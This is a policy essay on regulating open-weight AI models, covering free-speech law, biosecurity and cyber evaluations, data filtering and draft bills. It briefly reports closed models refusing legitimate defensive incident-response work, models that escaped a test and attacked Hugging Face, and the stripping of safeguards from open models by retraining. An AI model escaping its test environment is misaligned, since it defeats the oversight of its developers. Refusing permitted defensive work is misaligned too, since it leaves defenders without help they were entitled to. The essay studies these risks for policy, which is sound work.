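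Weights also produce text, which may be a better argument for protecting them. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that the text a model produces is speech and that the government should not decide what that text may contain. This would not automatically make the weights speech, but courts sometimes protect the means of producing speech. In 1983, the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used.

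The current justices may be less receptive. Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* finds that almost all of them expressed doubts about AI tools in the *NetChoice* cases of 2024, which concerned how social media companies select posts. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human being makes an expressive choice when an AI system decides which posts to remove. Whether someone may publish a model is a different question, so the cases are only weak evidence of how the justices would answer it.

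How a court classifies a rule determines what the government has to prove. If weights aren't speech, almost any reasonable purpose is enough. If weights are speech but the rule targets what they can do, the government needs an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas, and the rule must not restrict much more speech than necessary. An appeals court in New York took the second approach in 2001. It accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order barring a website from posting it.

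A prior restraint faces a far harder test. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Under that standard, a government would need strong evidence that an open model would soon cause grave harm before it could block that model's release. Evidence that the model might help a terrorist someday would probably not be enough.

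The government has met the standard at least once. In 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case six months later, after others had published similar information. It could face the same difficulty if it tried to block an American model when a comparable Chinese one was already online.

A rule against publishing models that can design pathogens would have a better chance in court than a rule about which political opinions a model may express, because the pathogen rule is easier to defend as regulation of what a product does. Thorlin (2026) concludes in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that the Supreme Court's rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

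Informal pressure is harder to challenge. In a 2024 case brought by the National Rifle Association, the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. But someone has to sue and prove the coercion, and a lab that expects clearance within two weeks has little reason to start a case that could last two years.

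### China licenses services while its firms publish weights

Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public an AI service able to influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. The service must uphold "core socialist values." Under a 2024 technical standard, a model should refuse at least 95 percent of the test questions that its developer expects it to reject. These rules give the government direct leverage over content, even though Chinese companies publish more strong open models than anyone else.

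The rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't stop DeepSeek from posting weights that foreigners can download and retrain to remove the censorship. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the Chinese authorities forbid. A Chinese company would still need the regulator's approval to offer that version to the public in mainland China.

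A state that controls AI services can therefore have great power over what most of its citizens see, even where weights circulate freely. Open weights mainly help people outside the state's reach and those inside it who can run a model privately. Beijing may not allow even that much openness for its best models. It has promoted AI as a global public good, but Lawfare notes that this position conflicts with the growing danger of the models. The tiered system now under discussion would require a security review for the strongest ones.

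### Whether law can contain the power

Supporters of regulation reply that democracies already license dangerous things without giving officials wide discretion. In the United States, nuclear plants need licenses, laboratories that hold anthrax must register, and anyone who makes or sells explosives needs a federal license. The government must issue an explosives license to every applicant who meets the conditions in the statute. It normally has 90 days to decide, and applicants can challenge a refusal in court. An official can't easily ask a quarry owner for a political favor in return for a license, because the owner knows what the law requires and when the decision is due.

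Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the day the company had to suspend access, said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Transformer agreed that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but called the June order the worst version of a licensing regime because it was arbitrary and came after the launch. Conner wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

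A statute alone is not enough to restrain officials. Commerce acted in June under a 2018 law that exempts export-control decisions from most of the court review that agency actions ordinarily face. The law's wording was broad enough for officials to claim a power that their department had disclaimed for years. Statutes restrain officials when they are specific, but a specific rule is harder to write for AI than for explosives, which chemists can define, because experts still disagree about how to measure whether a model gives real help to an attacker. If the law forbids only "unreasonable risk," officials keep most of their discretion.

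Some secrecy is defensible because the June order calls for a classified test of hacking ability, and publishing the questions might help attackers or let developers train their models to the test. That doesn't justify hiding who makes the decision, how long it may take or how a company can appeal. The administration has preferred voluntary promises. In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment to independent audits and internal controls. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes this as a continuation of self-regulation. If an official treats a company unfairly, the company can't rely on a moral commitment in court.

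Without a law, the government can still act, but only with powers created for other purposes. According to Just Security's analysis, Commerce may have no option except private, one-off orders as long as the administration rejects broader safety rules. A narrow licensing law could therefore leave officials with less leverage over any one company than Lutnick had over Anthropic in June, but only if it replaced these improvised powers. If Commerce could still cut off a model by letter, a company that had passed every test in the statute would have as much reason as before to keep officials happy. The law would, however, apply to many more companies, including open-weight developers that the summer's measures did not cover, and later administrations would inherit it.

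## How strong are the safety reasons for limiting release?

A limit on release that concentrates the market and gives officials new power could still be worth having if it prevented a bad enough disaster. In October 2026, Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* noted that developers and government testing institutes now consider such an attack a credible concern, but still treated it as a future event. The case for limiting release therefore rests mostly on laboratory trials, tests of what models can do, and reasoning about rare events.

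### Why open weights are harder to control

A closed lab protects its model by training it to refuse harmful requests, running separate filters on questions and answers, and checking for suspicious customers. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that none of these protections is reliable once the weights are public, because users can retrain the model, leave out the filters and run it where nobody monitors its use.

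Casper and colleagues report that people have already made thousands of versions of open text models with safeguards disabled, and that altered open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual images of children. This harm is serious and widespread, but the argument for limits is mostly about mass-casualty attacks.

A lab that keeps its model closed can also undo a mistake. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored the previous version. OpenAI could not do this for downloaded copies of its open model gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than 3 million times a month.

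Because publication is permanent, delaying a model that is probably harmless can make sense. Suppose a two-month delay for testing costs users $200 million, and there is a 1 percent chance that the model would cause $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so a test that catches half of all dangerous models saves $500 million on average, which justifies the delay. Now suppose the model is closed and its developer could withdraw it in time to prevent 90 percent of the damage. The same test then saves only $50 million, less than the delay costs, so the developer would do better to release the model and monitor it.

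This reasoning fails if testers learn nothing during the delay, or if a competitor publishes an equally capable model in the meantime. It also applies less to hacking than to biology. A model's ability to exploit today's software becomes less useful as people fix the flaws, whereas a model that could help someone make a dangerous virus could still do so in ten years.

### Marginal risk

An open model that explains something dangerous does little harm if people can learn it equally well from a library book. The NTIA applied this test, called marginal risk, in 2024.

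The size of the marginal risk depends on what the new model is compared with. Suppose a novice attempting something dangerous would succeed 1 percent of the time with the internet alone, 2 percent with the best open model already available, and 2.2 percent with a new one. The new model more than doubles the chance of success compared with the internet alone, but raises it by a tenth compared with the existing open model. A decision about whether to publish this one model should use the smaller figure. But a general rule might have stopped both models, so anyone judging the rule should use the larger one.

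Small increases in risk also add up. If ten releases in a row each raise the novice's chance by a tenth, it goes from 2 percent to 5.2 percent, even though no single release looks important. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, warns that a series of modest releases could take open models to a dangerous level. It advises developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well as the risk each release adds.

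The comparison also changes with what other companies do. After Moonshot published Kimi K3, an American open model of the same ability would have added little danger. Better safeguards on closed models increase the danger an open model adds. If anyone can trick a closed model into helping, an equally capable open model adds little, but once the closed labs fix that weakness, the open model becomes the easier way to get that help. A finding of low marginal risk, such as the NTIA's, therefore holds only for a while.

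### What the biology experiments found

The largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners in a biology laboratory found no clear effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off, and 76 to use the internet without AI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus.

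The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

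Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. Of the people with AI, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of those without it, and a larger share of the AI group reached each of 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI might have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their success rate. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

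More knowledgeable models could help if the beginners failed because of bad advice, but would make little difference if they lacked hands-on skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, while 2026 models are more accurate. The trial is therefore much weaker evidence about current models than its headline result suggests. But the reanalysis can't show how many of the beginners would have finished if they had been given correct advice, because the trial didn't test that.

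Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. They draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, which deserves serious weight but can't replace a trial.

The 2025 trial also can't show what people could do with today's agents, or after another year of practice using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. But the trial made some things easier than they would be for an attacker. Participants didn't have to find a laboratory or buy materials, and they did each task separately instead of carrying one project through to the end.

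Tests of newer models measure knowledge better than danger. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that OpenAI's latest closed model was highly capable on biology benchmarks but not a distinct step beyond earlier models. Models also had impressive benchmark scores in 2025, when the beginners gained so little from using them. Hong and colleagues, citing the 2026 International AI Safety Report, write that companies and governments rank biological misuse among the most important emerging risks, but that researchers have rarely studied whether high scores carry over to a physical laboratory. We would learn more from a new trial with late-2026 models than from another benchmark.

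SecureBio also found that, on one test of dangerous behavior, an early version of the model rarely refused requests with its outer filters off but refused every time with them on. OpenAI corrected the model itself before release. An open-weight developer could have made the same correction but couldn't have relied on the outer filters before then.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

A trial with beginners is weak evidence of what a skilled attacker could do after altering an open model. To test this, Wallace and colleagues retrained the larger gpt-oss model before its release in August 2025, so that it would comply with harmful requests and do as well as possible on biology and hacking tests. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but couldn't train such a model from scratch.

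The retrained model almost never refused requests, but it did worse than o3, OpenAI's closed model at the time, on every internal biology test except one, where it scored one point higher. It did about as well as o3 on tests by an outside organization. It was generally slightly better than the other open models in biology. It did worse than o3 at hacking, and it failed every simulated network attack unless the researchers gave it hints.

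OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell short of its "High" risk level, at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group concluded that even the retrained gpt-oss model did not reach that level. OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion because it wanted to release the model, but it published the method and much of the evidence. If anything, the comparison with other open models made gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was relative to them, because the researchers didn't retrain those models in the same way.

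The study is a good example of how to test an open model, but its reassuring result is out of date because open models are now more capable than those it compared. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's testing center, rated that open model about equal overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models in the test. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so the result shows weaker safeguards but not necessarily more dangerous help. CAISI also tested the model as published, whereas an attacker could first remove whatever refusals it has.

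### Can developers leave the dangerous knowledge out?

A developer could avoid much of this problem by publishing a model that never learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing documents about risky areas of biology from the training data and training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the rest. Their strictest filter removed 8 to 9 percent of the documents, including a good deal of harmless text, but the models did as well on unrelated subjects as models trained on the unfiltered data.

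The filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge after up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after a model has learned the material, usually failed within a few hundred steps. This is real progress, but a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore protects better against people who don't know where to find the information than against people who already have the documents.

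Results elsewhere have been mixed. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss, and the model's biology scores barely fell, which isn't surprising because the remaining data would still cover most topics. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), researchers instead removed individual words and word fragments, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. A filtered model with 1.8 billion weights would have needed about 7,000 times as much computation to match an ordinary one on medical text, and the method worked better on larger models. For specialized models that work with proteins, the UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) found that filtering works but retraining can sometimes undo it.

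Filtering also takes knowledge away from honest users. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by storing risky knowledge in separate parts of the model. During training, text about viruses mostly changes a small "virology" module, while general text changes the rest. The developer can later delete the module and could, in principle, publish the reduced model while giving vetted laboratories the full version.

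The team, from the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic, tested modular training on models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. Deleting a module worked about as well as never training on the material, and the deleted knowledge was hard to restore. One training run produced five versions of the model that would otherwise have needed five runs. But Kimi K3 is more than 500 times as large as the largest model tested, and the researchers have not worked out how to turn a modular model into one that follows instructions. After deletion, larger models also still did better than smaller ones on the deleted subjects, although they fell further behind ordinary models of their own size.

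None of these methods is likely to work as well for hacking. A virology module covers a fairly separate body of knowledge, but finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as writing or repairing one. Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an open problem, along with the possibility that a capable model could work out dangerous facts from harmless ones.

### Hacking and defense

Open models are now good enough at hacking to be a practical concern, although the best closed models are much better. In July 2026, the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, which tested the open model Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. K3 never took full control of the target, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

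K3 came closer in a simulated attack on a small company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It averaged 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The safeguards K3 came with did not stop it from attempting the attack.

If K3's true success rate is one in ten, an attacker who tries ten similar networks has about a 65 percent chance of breaking into at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰). But one success in ten attempts gives only a very rough estimate of that rate. The simulation also had no defenders or alarms, and it gave the model its first foothold in the network. K3 might do much worse against a well-run company, though many small organizations also have nobody watching their networks.

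Attacks on this scale are cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that a long attempt at the same simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 with Anthropic's older Opus models. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could afford to run it many times.

AISI found that open models lag closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, which it calls preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use those months to find and fix flaws before similar abilities are available without safeguards. This supports staggering releases more than permanently banning open models. The delay may help less than its length suggests, because abilities are growing so quickly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February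 2026 estimate that the length of hacking task a frontier model can reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, and newer models have beaten that trend. AISI cautions that open models may not match the latest jumps on the same schedule.

The best evidence that open models help defenders comes from the July break-in at Hugging Face, where the responders used GLM-5.2 after closed models refused much of the work. Fortune (2026) identified the closed models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI analysis of more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacking agents took hours instead of the usual days. The responders ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines, so they didn't have to send the attackers' data or the stolen credentials outside the company.

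The attack came from OpenAI's closed models, which had escaped from a test, so keeping the weights private had not prevented it. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), OpenAI had reduced some of the models' refusals for that test and took about ten days to identify the problem.

Still, this is one incident, and a narrower remedy might have worked. If Anthropic had let vetted security teams use a version of its models with fewer refusals, Hugging Face might not have needed an open one. Mishcon de Reya favors such tiered access, although a small company may not have registered before it is attacked. A rule that blocked only models stronger than GLM-5.2 would also have left that model available to Hugging Face. Hugging Face advised others to have a capable model ready on their own machines, but said the episode was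 "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models."

### Does wide access help the attacker or the defender?

In his July post for Anthropic, Dario Amodei wrote that he expected biology to favor the attacker. A capable enough model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while a defense would take years even in the best case. The open letter that Microsoft and others had signed three days earlier argues nearly the opposite about AI in general, saying that defenders need models comparable to the attackers' and that many teams with open models will find and fix more weaknesses.

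The letter's argument works fairly well for software. Once a programmer fixes a flaw, millions of computers can install the fix within days. A defender with a good model can also search its own code before an attacker does. But the argument depends on people installing fixes promptly, and many hospitals and factories run old equipment they rarely update. Mishcon de Reya points out that a defender has to cover every weakness, while an attacker needs only one. Wide access could therefore help Google defend itself and leave a rural hospital worse off.

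The argument that open models help defenders is much weaker for biology than for software, because people can't be vaccinated as quickly as software can be updated. During the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists designed vaccines within weeks of reading the virus's genetic sequence, but the first large Western trials took most of 2020, and distribution took far longer. An open model might speed up vaccine design, but design was already much faster than testing and distribution.

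Amodei's claim has two weak points. It assumes that attackers lack knowledge, but if the main obstacle is getting materials, companies that sell synthetic DNA could do more good by screening orders than governments could by limiting models. It also treats vaccines as the main defense, although earlier detection, better ventilation and protective masks could slow an outbreak even if no one knew in advance which virus to expect. The British government is investing in biological defense with AI, with up to £300 million in public money and company commitments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). Such work should reduce the attacker's advantage, but it will take time.

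Even if biology favors the attacker, open models are much worse than closed ones only if closed labs keep their safeguards working and their weights secure. Withholding a model also protects people only while others can't reproduce it. AI agents that could rebuild withheld tools from published papers would undermine limits on access, so AISI and SecureBio have built a test for this ability, described in AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026).

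Amodei presents his view as a concern to settle by testing, which is more defensible than assuming the answer. But his argument also depends on how many people want to start a pandemic and how quickly governments would respond, and tests before release can only measure what a model can do.

### How likely, and how bad?

The arguments for and against a limit can be put into a simple comparison. Let C be what the limit costs society each year, D the damage from a catastrophe, and r the amount by which the limit reduces the yearly chance of that catastrophe. On average, the limit is worth having if

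r × D > C

so it breaks even when r = C/D.

Suppose losing open models would cost $25 billion a year, about what Nagle and Yue estimated users worldwide could save by switching to them. A narrower rule that held back only a few dangerous models might cost a tenth as much. The table shows how much each limit would have to reduce the yearly risk to break even.

| Damage from the catastrophe | Limit costs $25 billion a year | Limit costs $2.5 billion a year |
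|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 25 percentage points | 2.5 points |
| $1 trillion | 2.5 points | 0.25 points |
| $10 trillion | 0.25 points | 0.025 points |
| $100 trillion | 0.025 points | 0.0025 points |

COVID-19 cost the world economy on the order of $10 trillion in lost output, not counting the lives lost. To justify its cost, the broad limit would have to reduce the annual probability of a disaster on that scale by 1 in 400. If the true reduction is 1 in 100, the limit prevents $100 billion of expected damage a year, four times its cost. If it is 1 in 10,000, the limit prevents only $1 billion a year, a small fraction of its cost. No experiment so far can distinguish between these cases, so two people who agree about every trial and benchmark can still reasonably reach opposite conclusions about the limit.

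The broad limit looks hard to justify as protection against ordinary cyberattacks, even very expensive ones, because it would have to prevent a $100 billion attack every four years, on average. Most of the safety case for a broad limit therefore depends on biological risks, or on the risk of a cyberattack far worse than any so far.

A limit would also remove only part of the risk, because some attackers would find another way. If nine out of ten would download an equally good foreign model, the limit removes only a tenth of the danger. For the broad limit to break even, the probability that open models cause a pandemic-sized disaster would then have to be 2.5 percent a year instead of 0.25 percent. This is a serious objection to any purely American limit while the strongest open models come from China.

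The cost of a limit should also include the losses of defenders who have to work without open models. If losing those models raised the yearly chance of a $1 trillion cyber disaster by one percentage point, the limit's expected cost would rise by $10 billion a year. A limit also gives power to companies and officials, a harm that nobody knows how to express in dollars.

Some people would put the damage far higher than any figure in the table, because a disaster might kill a large share of humanity. With D at $1,000 trillion, cutting the annual chance of disaster by 1 in 40,000 would justify the broad limit. But the same arithmetic would justify stopping closed models too, since thieves can steal their weights and OpenAI's models have already escaped from a test. Anyone who relies on it needs to explain why the limit should apply only to open release. Open models are harder to monitor and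 withdraw, which is a reason to treat them more strictly, but closed models still carry some risk.

The second column of the table is more favorable to limits. A rule that held back only models with dangerous biological abilities would leave most of today's open models available, so to be worthwhile it would need to lower the annual chance of a pandemic-sized disaster by only 1 in 4,000. Whether it would do so is still a guess about a rare event, but the requirement is much less demanding. The case for such a rule also assumes that officials can identify the dangerous models, and that developers can't make them safe enough to publish by leaving out the dangerous knowledge.

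## Which rules would reduce the danger with the least concentration?

The most promising design is a mandatory, publicly funded test for very capable models only, with a short hold on releasing those that fail, which developers could appeal. This would still burden open developers more than closed ones. Approval regimes and chip controls might remove more danger, but they would give officials more power or further shrink the supply of open models. Public funding alone spreads power but doesn't improve safety.

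*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills before Congress in early December 2026: the SAFE AI, FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run an evaluation program for advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. The leading closed labs also want mandatory tests. In September, OpenAI asked Congress for independent assessments and evaluations that a model must pass before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

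### When an open and a closed model both fail

Suppose a law allows a model's release only if no more than 2 percent of determined attempts get usable help with a biological weapon. An open model and a closed model both fail because 20 percent of attempts succeed. After a few weeks of work, the closed developer passes by adding a filter that catches 95 percent of the harmful answers, which lowers its rate to 1 percent. It can also limit biology questions to verified laboratories and close suspicious accounts.

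The open developer can't do any of this on other people's machines. Training the model to refuse won't help either if the testers retrain it as an attacker would. The developer could train a new model without the dangerous material, but that might cost as much as the first one and probably wouldn't remove the ability to hack. It could publish a weaker model, or sell access from its own servers, which would make it a closed developer. If it can't afford any of these, it has to withhold the model.

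The same rule therefore delays a closed developer by a few weeks but leaves an open developer without a product. Mishcon de Reya notes that a well-funded lab can afford mandatory testing more easily than a small open-source team. If a government paid for the tests, that difference in cost would disappear, but the open developer would still have no way to fix a model that fails.

This inequality is justified when it reflects a real difference in danger. In the example, attackers get help from the open model 20 times as often as from the filtered closed one. But if a trick for getting past the filter raised the closed model's rate to 15 percent, the two models would be almost equally dangerous, and a rule that kept only the open one off the market would mainly protect the closed lab. Testers should therefore put as much effort into attacking a closed lab's filters as into retraining an open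 model's weights, and keep doing so after release.

The inequality is also hard to justify if an equally capable open model is already online. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which its sponsors have since revised, is unclear about whether the existing model matters. It counts a model's help with a weapon as a catastrophic risk only if that help is "not publicly available," which seems to exempt a model that gives no more help than one people can already download. But another clause exempts information only if people can get it from "a source other than a foundation model." An American developer whose model was no better than Kimi K3 could not tell from this text whether K3's existence would count in its favor.

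American law also can't make Moonshot test a model before publishing it in China. Anthropic accepted in its July post that testing would have to be global to work, and Dario Amodei thought Beijing might agree because it too has reason to fear AI-designed biological weapons. Until Beijing agrees, a testing requirement could delay American open models while Chinese ones come out on time.

The Trump administration's voluntary framework avoids this problem by covering only closed models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, according to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, Wall Street Journal, 2026). But the framework leaves open models untested, and nobody can withdraw those once they are released.

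### Which models to test

Lawmakers can exempt small companies or less capable models. A start-up's model can be as dangerous as Google's, so exempting small companies could exempt dangerous models too. In its post, Anthropic praises industry proposals that exempt less capable models instead. These would exempt most start-ups and universities, but not a start-up that built a dangerous model.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on it at or before release. A developer that has also earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years must publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. A developer above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must retain a licensed organization to assess its safety at least every six months.

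The revenue test helps companies that give their models away. An open developer that had spent $12 billion and earned $2 billion would be exempt from the assessments every six months, although the Commerce Department could still block its model in an emergency. Meta and Nvidia would not benefit, because the bill counts all of a company's revenue. The exemption is good for competition, but an exempt model could be as dangerous as any other.

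A fixed computing threshold covers more developers as training runs use more computation. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, reported that the computation used in training had grown more than fourfold a year since 2017. The table shows what happens if a leading closed lab and an open developer both keep growing at that pace.

| Operations used in training | Leading closed lab | Open developer |
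|---|---|---|
| Now | 4 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| After one year | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| After two years | 6.4 × 10²⁷ | 4 × 10²⁶ |

The open developer never gains on the leader, because it always uses a sixteenth as much computation. But it starts well below a 10²⁶ threshold, reaches it after a year, and is at four times the threshold a year later. The same happens with a cost threshold. If a law covers models that cost over $100 million to train, a developer whose training costs start at $25 million and double every nine months reaches the threshold after 18 months.

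Whether the law should cover this developer depends on how dangerous its models are, not on how far it trails the leading lab. After two years it uses as much computation as the leading lab does now. The threshold is therefore justified if today's leading models are too dangerous to publish, but if they are safe enough, it burdens the developer without good reason.

A threshold can also become too lenient as better methods let developers build the same abilities with less computation. DeepSeek-V3, a strong model for its time, was trained with only about a thirtieth of 10²⁶ operations. The FRONTIER Act's July text lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them. This keeps officials from targeting a small company that has displeased the White House, but also from covering a dangerous model that took little computation to train.

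The bill could also burden companies that adapt other people's models, because it counts the computation from the original training run as well as any used in fine-tuning. On one reading, a start-up that spends $5,000 adapting a very large open model becomes a frontier developer and faces penalties of up to $1 million a day if it fails to publish the required report. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines largely avoid this problem by treating a company that modifies a model as the developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original computation.

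A better trigger would be a cheap screening test for dangerous abilities, followed by a full evaluation only for models that score high. In its September request, OpenAI also asked for rules based on capability. But vague capability rules let officials choose their targets. People familiar with the White House framework told Ramkumar that developers and officials could disagree about which models count as "state-of-the-art."

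The screening tests would also have to be good. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the most important requirements in OpenAI's proposed federal framework, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, depend on methods that don't exist yet. A law could still start with the tests already in use for biology and hacking, but it should not let officials block a model over a risk they can't measure.

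### Approval before release

Under approval regulation, a developer can't release a model until officials agree. If a rule only lets officials block dangerous models, the developer can release a model unless they act. According to Hashim and colleagues, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system of the first kind, in effect formalizing what the Trump administration already does. An earlier Senate proposal, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, defined deployment to include open-source release, so developers of open models would also have had to submit them. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the bill made government testing mandatory above a computing threshold.

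*Certified Safe* gives a detailed plan for approval, modeled on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. A developer would apply for permission before starting a very large training run. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the regulator and developer would agree on an experiment to check each one. If the model passed, the regulator would issue conditions for using it and keeping it safe afterward. An open-weight developer could run the experiments but could not promise to keep other people's copies of the model safe.

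The plan's main evidence is that American commercial aviation had only two deaths from 2010 until the report came out, with over ten million flights a year. But two companies, Boeing and Airbus, make nearly all of the world's large airliners. Certification probably isn't the main reason, since designing a new airliner costs billions of dollars, but the comparison still gives no reason to expect a competitive market under approval rules.

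Advocates of licensing recognized early that it could concentrate power. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), who included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, admitted in *Frontier AI Regulation* that regulation can increase incumbents' power even when the regulator has enough expertise. They wrote that the people designing regulation should actively combat this. They proposed subsidies to help smaller organizations comply, and wanted to limit licensing to the riskiest activities, where other rules seemed inadequate. They also thought that licensing the models of 2023 could be excessive.

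These are reasonable answers to the problem of fixed costs, but they don't help a developer whose product can't meet the conditions. One suggested condition for a development license was enough security to prevent theft of the model, which makes little sense for a company that plans to publish the weights a month later.

*Certified Safe* lists the burden of regulation as one of five major challenges and doubts that a computing threshold can filter out safe models. It recommends research on both problems, and strict information security at the regulator to prevent the theft of competitors' secrets. It counts the small number of frontier models as an advantage, because a regulator can examine a few models more easily than many. However, an agency built for a handful of applicants might come to see new developers as extra work.

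Delay is the other large drawback. The 1938 drug law gave the FDA 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and the 1962 law extended that to 180 days. If only open models had to wait 180 days, their lag behind closed models in hacking would grow from four to seven months to 10 to 13 months. If closed models had to wait just as long, the lag would stay the same, but buyers would get every new model later.

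### Letting open models follow behind

A milder rule would let a developer publish an open model once comparable closed models had been on sale for, say, six months. Open models already trail closed ones by about that long, so most developers would hardly have to wait. The delay would help much more against hacking than against biological weapons.

Such a rule would make it illegal for an open developer to release a more advanced model than closed labs have released. It could also let closed labs control the timing of open releases, because the six-month waiting period would never start if a lab kept its best model for its own use. Lawmakers could fix this by starting the waiting period when an open developer submits its own model for testing, regardless of what closed labs have released.

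The Manhattan Institute proposes a trade with the closed labs, which want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. In return, the labs would commit to publishing capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. The institute argues that developers choose Chinese models partly because American open releases are irregular and therefore hard to plan around.

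This design is the most likely to reduce both concentration and danger, because it adds tested models to the market. Labs allowed to cooperate on security might also start to cooperate on prices, but they would gain little from that while a good open model was available, as in the textbook market described earlier. The promised releases would therefore protect buyers from the deal's worst side effect, provided the law defined how capable the open versions must be. A lab that didn't need the antitrust protection could refuse to take part.

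### Protection from lawsuits

A liability safe harbor protects a company from lawsuits if it meets certain conditions. For open models, the law could protect developers from claims over what strangers did with altered copies, as long as the developers had tested the original model and published the results.

Suppose a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to $10 billion of damage. If courts would hold the developer responsible, a company the size of Meta faces an expected bill of $10 million. A start-up with $50 million in assets couldn't pay more than that, so its expected bill is only $50,000. Lawsuits over a catastrophe therefore deter rich companies most, which are also the ones that can afford to train the strongest open models. A safe harbor from this liability could persuade some of them to keep publishing.

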